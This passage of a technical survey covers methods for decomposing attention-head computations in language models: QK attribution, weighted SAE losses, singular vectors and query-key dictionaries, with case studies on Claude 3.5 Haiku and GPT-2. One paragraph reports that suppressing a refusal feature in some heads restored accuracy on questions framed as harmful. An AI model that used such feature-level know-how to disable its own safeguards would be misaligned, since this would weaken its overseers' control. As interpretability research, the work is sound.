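to the edge between them, where A_h(t, s) is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's. The expression in brackets gives the amount of the target direction that the head's OV circuit produces from the source direction. The whole edge is the sum of these loadings plus what the MLP contributes and what the stream carries over unchanged. The loadings pick out the heads worth examining, and QK attribution then breaks down those heads' scores.

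This works only if at most one attention layer lies between the two features. The original graphs used transcoders, which replace the MLPs, so two connected features could be many layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, information can take 13 routes through each layer, including the one that bypasses the heads. Over four layers that makes 28,561 routes, not counting the different tokens it might pass through.

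Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of placing features between the attention layers: SAEs on the output of each attention layer, multi-token transcoders (sparse replacements for attention layers that reuse the model's attention patterns), and SAEs on the residual stream. They chose the residual stream because the other two accumulated errors across layers, until error terms dominated the attributions. An SAE on the stream reconstructs the running total afresh at every layer, so the errors of one layer's SAE do not carry into the next. They give no figures for this comparison and call the choice provisional. One drawback is that contributions that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt at hand.

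Many heads can contribute to an edge, and although head loadings can rank them, someone still has to interpret them. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads of ordinary GPT-2 were needed to account for 80% of the attribution, compared with five in a version of the model trained further to make its attention patterns sparse.

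### Aunt Sally and the banana

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, and the original attribution graph showed little more than that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" token. Using QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found that the responsible heads attended both to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles.

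To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The value vectors were unchanged, so the features must have acted through attention. The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

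The earlier step of the induction mechanism was also visible. At the first "Sally", heads attended to the preceding "Aunt" because "first name" features in the query matched "title before a name" features in the key. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account, although it would be needed to explain attention in a text with several titled names.

The longer name "Aunt Mary Sue" showed two separate matches between query and key features. "Mary" features in the query matched "token after Mary" features in the key, as the standard account of induction predicts, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query matched the same features in the key. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak. A single pair of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side, can't produce this pattern, so these heads need at least two pairs.

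A prompt that asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow gives a better argument for sharing features between heads. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" in place of "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attended from the colour to "banana". In one group, pairing the banana feature with the yellow feature raised the attention score, and pairing it with the red feature lowered it. In the other group, the effects were reversed. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The features at "banana" that fed into the answer differed only somewhat between the prompts and did not clearly explain the different answers. The clearer difference was in which heads attended. When the researchers reduced a "yellow" feature and increased a "red" one in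 the queries of these heads alone, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

### Multiple-choice questions

In the July 2025 work, Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A small set of heads carried the letter B to the answer. Their attention scores depended mainly on "correct answer" features in the keys, which interacted with query features for having to answer a multiple-choice question. The key features also interacted with the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further runs, adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer, which supported the proposed mechanism.

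The graph only partly explained how the model had identified 1945 as correct. It showed contributions from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War 2" in the question, but error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. When the error is kept as an explicit term, researchers know how much of the computation runs through it but have no features to describe that part.

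Outside evidence on the "correct answer" account is mixed. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found that the stream at the line break after an option often contains a strong signal about whether that option is correct. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that this signal can't exist when the options come before the question, because a token can't attend to later ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, against 98.6% with the question first. Across three combinations of Llama models and question sets, nearly the same heads contributed to the answer in both orders.

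The post acknowledges that the same heads might serve two different mechanisms. A breakdown of the heads' scores could show whether they do, which a list of heads can't. Later work by Luger and colleagues suggests that heads can work this way. They returned to one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads and found it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues. In each setting, a different set of features marked some content as relevant, and the head copied that content. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head does one general job, though they examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

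Most of these cases rest on one prompt each. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a broader test with 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In about 93% of these cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, but the answer-selecting heads often attended to the wrong one.

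QK attribution showed that a refusal feature in the query interacted with features for harmful content in the keys, which lowered the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same kind of head. There was no significant interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" features, which it might have been expected to counteract. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

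Interventions on the key side had less predictable effects. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. This may be because the SAE-like dictionary missed something. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature, in ways the researchers had not yet worked out.

### Competition between tokens

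QK attribution breaks down a single attention score, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. A head may attend to a token only because every alternative scores even lower. A head that attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B would look unremarkable in the breakdown of any single score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to identify which terms determined where the head attended. Luger and colleagues still listed this as a limitation nearly a year later.

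For two tokens j and l, there is a simple partial remedy. The ratio of their attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

log (a_j / a_l) = s_j − s_l = x_q^T W_QK (x_j − x_l) / √d_head

This difference is also linear in the query's stream and in the keys' streams, so the same expansion is still exact. Anything the two keys share cancels. The researcher still has to choose the rival token, and there are hundreds of candidates when a head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens.

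The same reasoning shows that some large terms in a ranked list have little effect. A term that combines a query feature with the key-side bias is about the same for every key, so the softmax largely cancels it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) makes this separation systematic. Its authors first compute the average activation at each position in a text, just before the heads read it, and use a crosscoder to reconstruct only the deviation from that average. Each query and key then has a mean part and a part specific to the text, and the score splits into four terms:

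| Query part | Key part | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | How attention depends on position, whatever the text |
| Mean | Specific | Which tokens attract attention from any query |
| Specific | Mean | An effect of the query that is usually similar for all keys, so the softmax mostly cancels it |
| Specific | Specific | Which queries match which keys |

The second row corresponds to the interaction Kamath and colleagues found between the query's bias and "correct answer" features. The fourth row contains the matches between pairs of features and expands into the same kind of double sum as QK attribution. In an example from the 2026 paper, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other pair active at the two tokens. If this were typical, a short list of pairs could describe a head well.

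The evidence for that is limited. The model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple children's stories, and the paper presents its analysis of attention as unfinished. The paper's four terms also add up to the attention score computed from the reconstruction, so they leave out the reconstruction error, which Kamath and colleagues keep.

A short list of pairs can also miss the exact conditions under which a head attends. For the head that attends between the two tokens of a year, Luger and colleagues found the expected pairs, such as a "776" feature in the query with a "1" feature in the key. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cut-off that was not apparent from the individual breakdowns.

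### Testing features through the weights

Liu and Deng use the weights to predict which features will matter to a head before running the model, whereas the case studies start from a text and look for the features that matter in it. Liu and Deng worked with existing residual-stream SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For every pair of features in a dictionary, they computed the score that a head in the next layer would give if one feature supplied the query and the other the key. They then applied a softmax over all features as keys, as if each feature were a token.

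From these simulated patterns, Liu and Deng selected two groups of features. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten most attended keys together receive more than 95% of its attention. It counts as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 10% and 0.9%. They suggest that one reason for the difference is Llama's larger dictionary, because each feature competes with more features and a large dictionary may split one concept among several features, each with a weaker effect.

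To test the predictions, Liu and Deng took up to 100 selected features per layer and ran the model on the text that activated each one most. They removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how the attention pattern changed in the head they had singled out. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same token, had a direction vector of nearly the same length, and met neither criterion in any head.

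Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern far more than removing the comparison feature. The median ratio of the two changes, measured by KL divergence, was typically around 100 and ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers and models. For key hubs, Liu and Deng measured the change in average attention from later tokens, and the median ratios ranged from 9 to 37. Query specialists had a larger effect than the comparison feature in 93 to 100% of pairs, and key hubs did in 88 to 98%.

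The query ratios are similar to the key ratios after adjusting for how KL divergence scales. For small errors, it grows with the square of the change in the scores, so a ratio of 100 means that the scores changed about 10 times as much. Taking square roots puts the query ratios between about 7 and 46. The effects were modest in absolute terms. Removing a key hub typically changed the average attention from later tokens by about 0.001, although averaging over 50 to 80 later tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them.

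Some of the gap may also come from the comparison method. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two direction vectors but not the features' activations. They chose a text on which the selected feature's activation peaked, whereas the comparison feature only had to be active. If the comparison feature's activation was a third as large, that alone would produce a ninefold difference in KL divergence. Activation would have to differ about tenfold to account for a typical query ratio by itself.

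Even with that caveat, the experiment is good evidence that some residual-stream features influence attention, and that one can find them from the weights. Because the SAEs' training ignored attention, the experiment is the kind of independent check that Bricken and colleagues wanted to preserve.

Liu and Deng's experiment does not show that the dictionary contains everything the heads read. They left the reconstruction error out of their derivation, arguing that a well-trained SAE captures the dominant structure of the stream. When they removed a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the true stream and left the error in place, so the heads could still read whatever the SAE had missed. A direction that steers attention but has no feature in the dictionary could not have appeared in either of their groups.

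## The case for weighting errors by the head's own weights

An attention head's weights, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, already determine which directions it responds to before anyone trains an SAE. A squared-error loss does not use this information. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, suggest that this may be one reason for the known shortcomings of SAEs. Researchers can either include the weights in the SAE's loss or derive directions from them without training an SAE.

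### A weighted loss

The smallest change is to replace the squared error with e^T M e:

L = (x − x̂)^T M (x − x̂) + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

Here M is a fixed 768 × 768 matrix, and the rest of the SAE stays the same. If M is the identity, this is the ordinary loss. If M is W_QK^T C_q W_QK / d_head, the first term is the expected squared error in the attention score from errors on the key side, as derived earlier. For the query side, the corresponding M is W_QK C_k W_QK^T / d_head. For the values, it is W_OV^T W_OV, which measures how far an error moves the head's output.

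Suppose an SAE can learn only one more feature. Leaving out feature A adds 5 to the average squared error, and leaving out feature B adds 0.2, so the SAE learns A under ordinary training. If M multiplies squared error along A's direction by 0.01 and along B's by 1, the increases become 0.05 and 0.2, and the SAE learns B instead.

An M built from one head's keys would favour the information that determines where that head attends. It has rank at most 64, so errors in at least 704 directions would not add to the loss, and training would never correct them. Other heads couldn't use the reconstruction. Part of each feature's direction would also be arbitrary, making it hard to trace the feature to the component that wrote it. Adding a small multiple of the identity to M would reduce both problems, but each head would still need its own SAE.

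Summing M over the heads of a layer would allow one SAE per layer. The sum favours directions that many heads read or that a few heads read strongly. The heads with the largest weights dominate it, whether or not they matter to the model's behaviour. The sum also ignores how sharply each head attends, although a head that concentrates on one token is less sensitive to small errors. Scaling each head's term could correct for this, but it would require data on how the head attends.

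A third option builds M from gradients of the model's output. Let g be the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to the stream. With M = E[g g^T], the weighted error approximates the average squared change in that log probability. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) describes a closely related result, that for small errors the KL divergence after a splice is approximately ½ e^T F e. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predictions change in each direction. F differs from token to token, so a fixed M would have to average it over tokens.

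A gradient-based M counts every route to the output, including the MLPs and all later layers, so it is less specific to attention. In GPT-2 small, other heads take over when the name movers fail, so this M might give little weight to the directions that the name movers read. Using it also resembles training an SAE end to end on the model's predictions.

### What researchers have tried

No one appears to have published an SAE trained on an error weighted by an attention head's matrices. Weighting errors has improved KV cache compression, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't show what features such an SAE would learn.

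The closest work with gradients leaves the loss alone. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, first disturbed GPT-2's activations and found that the size of a disturbance was a poor guide to its effect on the model's loss. Depending on direction, the effect of a given disturbance varied by up to three orders of magnitude. They then modified the TopK SAE so that it keeps the k features with the largest values of

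z_i (1 + β |d_i^T g|)

where z_i is the feature's activation before selection, g is here the gradient of the model's cross-entropy, and β sets how much the gradient counts. A moderately active feature can thus displace a more active one if it points in a direction that affects the prediction. The error that training minimizes is still the ordinary squared error.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the cross-entropy slightly less. With 32 active features per token, it never used 34% of its dictionary, compared with 43% for the TopK SAE. Adding one of its feature directions to the residual stream raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature, on average, over five times as much as adding a TopK direction did. Three human raters, who did not know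 which SAE a feature came from, found the two SAEs' features similarly interpretable.

So accounting for downstream effects can help without obviously reducing interpretability. Olmo and colleagues also report that putting gradients into the loss tended to be unstable and compute-intensive. That counts against a loss that needs a new gradient for every token, but less against a fixed M computed once before training. A weakness of their own method is that the cross-entropy gradient depends on the actual next token, so the choice of features can reflect information that isn't available to the model at that point.

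Whitening also changes how an SAE treats different directions. It rotates and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Measuring the error in whitened coordinates is equivalent to setting M to the inverse covariance of the activations, which is called a Mahalanobis loss. This would stop high-variance directions from dominating, but it would give directions that no head reads as much weight as those that heads do read.

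Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before encoding them, but undid the whitening before measuring the error, so their loss is also ordinary squared error. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, variance explained fell from 0.81 to 0.77, while the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Both measures changed by about as much for TopK SAEs. Scores on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept improved greatly for the L1 SAEs but not significantly for TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that whitening uses some of the dictionary to represent noise. Weighting by the head's matrices might avoid this, since a head gains little from reading noise.

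A few huge activations can dominate the ordinary error, so it can be low even when an SAE misses much of the remaining variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard SAE with 64 active features left only 0.4% of the total variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained, but 13.7% of what the paper calls content variance.

Two other works reweight the error, though without reference to attention. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues theoretically that the usual loss measures errors in the activation, where features are mixed, and that reweighting brings it closer to measuring errors in the features themselves. The SAE in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) removes a scaling from the activations before the encoder, restores it after the decoder, and removes it again to measure the error. The tests on real models cover reconstruction,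 label detection and steering.

### Singular vectors of W_QK

The singular value decomposition rewrites W_QK as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

Each u_k is a direction of length one on the query side, each v_k is its partner on the key side, and the singular value σ_k is the strength of the pair. The u_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v_k. In GPT-2 small there are at most 64 pairs per head. The attention score becomes

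s = Σ_k σ_k (u_k^T x_q)(v_k^T x_k) / √d_head

A term is large only if the query's stream has a large component along u_k and the key's stream has a large component along v_k. The sum has at most 64 terms, whereas QK attribution with 50 active features per token has 2,704. If the features that make a head attend lie along a few of these pairs, most of the 64 terms will be small.

In a language model, it is hard to check whether the singular vectors of a head's W_QK line up with the features the head uses, because nobody knows the true features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore built a toy model that learns feature directions and a head's weights together. Its loss has one term for recovering the active features from a token's vector and another for attending when one chosen feature is present in the query and another in the key. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one such pair,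 W_QK ended up with a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

They also prove that if a head should attend only when feature x_1 is in the query and y_1 is in the key, then after training W_QK has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X^(−1) x_1 and Σ_Y^(−1) y_1. The matrices Σ_X and Σ_Y summarize how all the query-side and key-side features are spread over the space. If the spread is even, the singular vectors match the feature directions exactly. Otherwise, each singular vector is the feature's direction corrected for its overlap with other features. This corrected direction is good for detecting the feature but differs from the direction in which earlier layers write it. When the researchers spread the toy features about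 as unevenly as SAE features for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

If alignment holds in real models, a few pairs of singular vectors should account for where a head attends. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this. Because a head's attention depends on differences between scores, they broke down the gap between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. In the Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification, one to four pairs were typically enough to reach the full gap by the end of training. The number was also low for most heads in GPT-2 small, across 128 prompts.

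The count can understate the number of large terms, because it stops as soon as the largest terms add up to the total, and the remaining terms can still be large if they cancel. A second measure, which compares the sizes of all the terms, also showed the breakdown becoming more concentrated during Pythia's training. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the directions themselves matter, but it doesn't show that they are features. Some heads also showed no strong concentration.

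The Pythia results also suggest that the weights alone are an unreliable guide to importance, since the largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. A pair with a small σ_k can contribute a lot if the streams have large components along u_k and v_k. The weighted error accounts for this through C_q and C_k, which come from data.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues asked a language model to describe their signals, each of which is one component's output along one singular direction. They then tested whether a judge model accepted each description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Meeting the standard shows only that a description does better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small and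 0.60 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work.

### Contrastive covariances

A head's singular vectors come without labels. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a concept first, then look for the directions that a head uses to match it. Their method works on the queries and keys, after W_Q and W_K have discarded what the head doesn't read.

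Take a list of fruits, animals and vehicles followed by a request for the fruits. Some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the items in the requested category. For such a head, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the query at the end of many prompts, together with keys that match the request and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
2. Average the matrix q k^T separately over matching and non-matching pairs, and subtract: ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match]. Whatever the two groups share cancels.
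3. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔC and keep enough singular vectors to cover 99% of its squared size. The left vectors are the concept's directions in the queries, and the right vectors are its directions in the keys.
4. Swap the parts of two tokens' keys that lie along these directions, and see whether attention moves from one token to the other.

The diagonal entries of ΔC sum to the average difference between the two groups' scores before division by √d_head. A direction in ΔC therefore contributes to this difference only to the extent that its query-side and key-side vectors point the same way.

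In a toy task with known concepts, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for them all. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping within this five-dimensional subspace moved attention between categories much more than swapping within a random subspace of the same size. Some attention did not move, so the head must also use something outside that subspace.

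In the second test, the model had to say which of several boxes contained a given object. A model can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. To isolate identity, Lee and colleagues compared the key of the correct box with the key of the same box in a copy of the prompt that had a different object in both the list and the question. To isolate place, they kept the queried object fixed and shuffled the list. Place took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces had almost no effect. The researchers could also split each attention score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder.

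The main drawback is that someone has to know what to look for. Finding a nine-dimensional subspace for identity also doesn't separate it into individual features. In the toy task, heads sometimes split what the researchers had defined as one concept into several independent parts.

### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't need to choose a concept first. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product B A of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Each row of A and the corresponding column of B form one unit, which reads a few coordinates of the input and writes to a few coordinates of the output. The fit minimizes

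E ‖W x − B A x‖²

over a sample of real activations. If δ is the error in one row of W, its contribution is δ^T C δ, with C = E[x x^T]. This has the same form as the weighted SAE loss with the roles exchanged: activations determine which errors in the weights matter.

The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small, removing about 68% of the nonzero entries. The relative squared error was below 4% in every layer for the combined query, key and value matrix, but reached about 6% for the attention output matrices in some middle layers. These errors added up, and with every matrix replaced, the model's cross-entropy was 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining entries lowered it to 3.44.

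A control experiment on one MLP matrix tested the effect of the weighting by comparing fits with and without it. With 75% of the entries removed, the unweighted fit was closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 37% compared with 41% for the weighted fit. But the weighted fit preserved the model's predictions better when sparsity was high.

Since queries and keys are now sums over units, each attention score expands into pairs of units, much as QK attribution expands it into pairs of features. Yan and colleagues ran 2,160 combinations of heads, pairs and prompts and studied the one with the clearest response. In that head, the sparse factors reproduced the attention pattern with a KL divergence of 0.04. Removing one query unit shifted attention sharply to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775. One selected case doesn't show that such units are usually meaningful,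 and there is some reason to doubt that they are. The units are sparse in the stream's individual coordinates, so an equivalent model with a rotated stream would generally give different units.

### More features than dimensions

The main objection to singular vectors is that they must be perpendicular and there can be at most d_head of them. Features in superposition are not perpendicular, and a head might respond to hundreds of them.

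In the toy model, the features that the head used became perpendicular to the others during training, which reduced interference between them. When the head had to use more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a pair of singular vectors, though most singular vectors still lined up with a feature. But the toy model has only one head. In a language model, dozens of heads and MLPs read the same residual stream, and an arrangement of features that suits one of them may not suit the others.

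Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer-selecting head is probably an example of sharing, because its key matrix maps several nearly perpendicular features close together. A singular vector for that head might mean something like "relevant content" and match none of the individual features. That could accurately describe what the head attends to, but a researcher couldn't use it to identify which feature was present in a given text.

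Another problem is that the decomposition is not unique when a head gives several concepts equal weight. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two pairs of vectors together leaves W_QK unchanged. The rotation test in Pythia suggests that the singular vectors are not arbitrary in general, but a nine-dimensional subspace for identity may well contain directions with equal singular values.

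Unlike the singular value decomposition, a weighted SAE could learn thousands of directions within the 64 dimensions of a rank-64 M from a single head, and those directions could be at any angle to one another. The sparsity penalty would single out one decomposition among many, as perpendicularity does in the singular value decomposition. If M were built from a head's keys, the SAE would in effect learn a sparse dictionary for the keys.

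## The case for reconstructing queries, keys and attention patterns

Training an SAE directly on a head's keys is a simpler alternative to weighting its errors by the head's key matrix. One can also train it on the attention scores or the attention pattern, which the head computes later. The later the target, the fewer harmless errors the loss penalizes, and the less the dictionary has to describe.

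### Three possible targets

A hat marks a reconstruction, so q̂ is the reconstructed query and Â is the attention pattern computed from the reconstructed queries and keys.

| Target | Typical loss | What the loss leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | ‖q̂ − q‖² + ‖k̂ − k‖² | Everything in the stream that W_Q and W_K discard |
| Scores | (ŝ − s)² | Also key errors perpendicular to the queries, and any rotation applied to both queries and keys |
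| Pattern | D_KL(A ‖ Â) | Also equal shifts of all the scores for one query, and most errors in very low scores |

Suppose a query's scores for three tokens are 10, 3 and 0, and the reconstructed scores are 10, 0 and 3. The squared score error is 18, but the first token gets 99.9% of the attention either way, and the KL divergence between the patterns is only about 0.003. Training on the pattern barely penalizes this error, so the dictionary is free to represent something else.

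This saving can make the reconstruction inaccurate when the text changes. If a researcher deletes the first token, the model gives the second token 95% of the attention, but the reconstruction gives it 5%. Training on varied text guards against this error as long as some texts lack a token like the first one. Scores can also show where a head nearly attended. When Lee and colleagues split a head's scores into a part for an object's place in a list and a part for its identity, in one example the head gave some of its score to the wrong boxes. The softmax can hide such mistakes, so training a dictionary on patterns does little to make it represent them.

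### SAEs trained on queries and keys

In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project, Farrell trained separate SAEs on the queries and keys of single heads, using squared error and an L1 penalty. The heads came from GPT-2 small and a two-layer transformer without MLPs.

| Head | Vector | Dictionary size | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, two-layer model | Query | 256 | 5.2 | 97% |
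| Previous-token head, two-layer model | Key | 256 | 4.3 | 92% |
| Induction head, two-layer model | Query | 8,192 | 110 | 99.2% |
| Induction head, two-layer model | Key | 8,192 | 92 | 88% |
| Induction head, GPT-2 small | Query | 8,192 | 91 | 97.6% |

The previous-token head of the two-layer model gave the clearest result. Nearly every feature represented a single position in the text, and the query feature for position 40 had a large dot product with the key feature for position 39. In GPT-2 small, each feature of a previous-token head covered 10 to 20 positions. Varying the dictionary size from 128 to 16,384 and the L1 penalty by a factor of 1,000 did not narrow the features.

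The induction heads needed far more active features. A query in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so 64 numbers describe it exactly, and an SAE that uses 91 features per query does not give a sparser description. Farrell argues that L0 can mislead here, because a few features may account for most of the effect. One test used the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". With the reconstructed attention pattern, the two-layer model gave "urs" a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.89 originally. Removing one feature of the keys, which marks a token that follows "D", lowered the probability to 0.008. Keeping that feature and removing all the other key features still gave 0.78.

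The result for the same prompt was worse in GPT-2 small, where the induction head's attention to the correct token fell from 0.63 to 0.13, although the query SAE recovered 97.6% of the loss. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so its loss is weak evidence of whether a particular one still works.

Farrell also looked briefly at a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, with 256 features per dictionary. The reconstruction roughly reproduced the attention pattern, including the attention from the last token to "Mary". The strongest pair of features combined a key feature for first names with a query feature for names having appeared earlier. But the same pair linked the last token to both occurrences of "John", so it can't explain why the head prefers "Mary". Farrell suggested training on scores or patterns instead, partly because it was hard to lower L0 without losing the heads' function.

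Two works from 2026 use query or key SAEs for other purposes. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) train one SAE per query head with the same kind of loss. To steer a model towards a safe route through a grid maze, for example, they move the features' activations step by step towards the average for safe routes, then decode the result into queries. Changing the queries at layer 17 disturbed later layers ten to a hundred times less than changing the residual stream with the same nominal strength. Some of this gap is expected, because a change to the residual stream carries forward directly, while a change to a query affects later layers only by changing where the head attends. Successful steering also doesn't show that the features explain the head's attention.

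*S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a TopK SAE on keys and also uses it to encode queries, so both share one set of features. The system reads a long text in chunks, records which features are active in each token's key, and discards the keys. Given a question, it encodes the question's queries and scores each token in the text by the features its key shares with them, giving rare features more weight. Feature overlap thus replaces the dot product. On a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 25.01 with the full text and 24.87 with passages chosen by a hybrid version of the system. That version also uses keyword search, so its score doesn't isolate the features' contribution.

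A shared dictionary works only if a query and the keys it matches activate the same features. The evidence for this is mixed. Lee and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a head in Llama-3.1-8B that picks out items of a requested category. Queries and keys for the same category lined up in two of the three main directions of variation, but the largest direction separated all queries from all keys. An SAE trained only on keys may therefore encode queries poorly. Counting shared features also ignores pairs of different features that are not perpendicular, even though these pairs contribute to the dot product.

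All of these SAEs minimize squared error in the vectors, so they use features to represent variation that the softmax discards. Much of this variation is unrelated to attention. The residual stream carries information that later layers use, and unless W_K removes it completely, some of it ends up in the keys. This information differs from token to token, so an SAE trained on the keys has to learn features for it.

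### Training on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, appear to have been the first to train sparse dictionaries on the attention pattern itself. They use two transcoders for each layer, one for queries and one for keys. Both read the normalised residual stream:

q̂ = b_Q + Σ_i f_i(x_q) u_i

k̂ = b_K + Σ_j g_j(x_k) w_j

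The f_i and g_j are feature activations, and u_i and w_j are the features' output directions. In GPT-2 small, each output has 768 entries, the concatenated 64-dimensional queries or keys of all twelve heads, so one feature can contribute to several heads.

Write A(q, k) for the attention pattern that a set of queries and keys produces, and D for the KL divergence between two patterns. Leaving out the relative weights of the terms, the loss is

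L = D[A(q, k), A(q̂, k̂)] + D[A(q, k), A(q̂, k)] + D[A(q, k), A(q, k̂)] + sparsity penalty

The sparsity penalty is L0.5, the sum of the square roots of the activations. Four activations of 0.25 are penalized twice as much as one activation of 1, whereas L1 would penalize them equally. L0.5 therefore favors a few strong features more than L1 does.

The first term penalizes errors in the attention pattern when the transcoders supply both the queries and the keys. This term alone doesn't determine the queries and keys, because rotating both by the same amount leaves their dot products unchanged. Suppose q and k are both (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. If the transcoders return (0, 1) for both, the dot product is still 1 and the loss is no higher. But the reconstructed query has a dot product of 0 with the model's true key. The two mixed terms rule this out by pairing reconstructed queries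 with true keys, and true queries with reconstructed keys.

The mixed terms don't bring back the waste of squared error. With true keys, the pattern comes out right whenever q̂ gives the same score differences as q, that is, when

(q̂ − q)^T (k_j − k_l) = 0

for every two tokens j and l that the query can attend to. This fixes the query only along directions in which those keys differ.

A shared rotation would also leave the analysis that follows unchanged, because the analysis depends only on the dot products u_i^T w_j, which stay the same when every u_i and w_j rotates together. The rotation would matter for comparing the reconstructed queries with the model's own, or for substituting only the reconstructed queries or only the reconstructed keys into the model. Without the mixed terms, training still converged, but more slowly and to a slightly worse fit.

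### Selecting pairs of features

The transcoders show which features the queries and keys contain. To find out which query features matter to which key features, Wynroe and Sharkey compute the dot product of u_i and w_j within each head h:

F_ij^h = (u_i^h)^T w_j^h

With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, this table has about 69 million entries. Picking out the largest ones would be misleading for two reasons. First, the table ignores how active the features are. An entry of 2 contributes 0.02 to the dot product if both activations are 0.1, while an entry of 0.1 contributes 2.5 if both are 5. Second, some pairs of features never occur together. A model can save space by giving such features similar directions, since they can't interfere with each other, so a large entry may never contribute to the dot product on any text.

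The solution is a second round of training, which learns a mask m_ij^h for the table. The score becomes

ŝ^h = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_q) m_ij^h F_ij^h g_j(x_k) / √d_head

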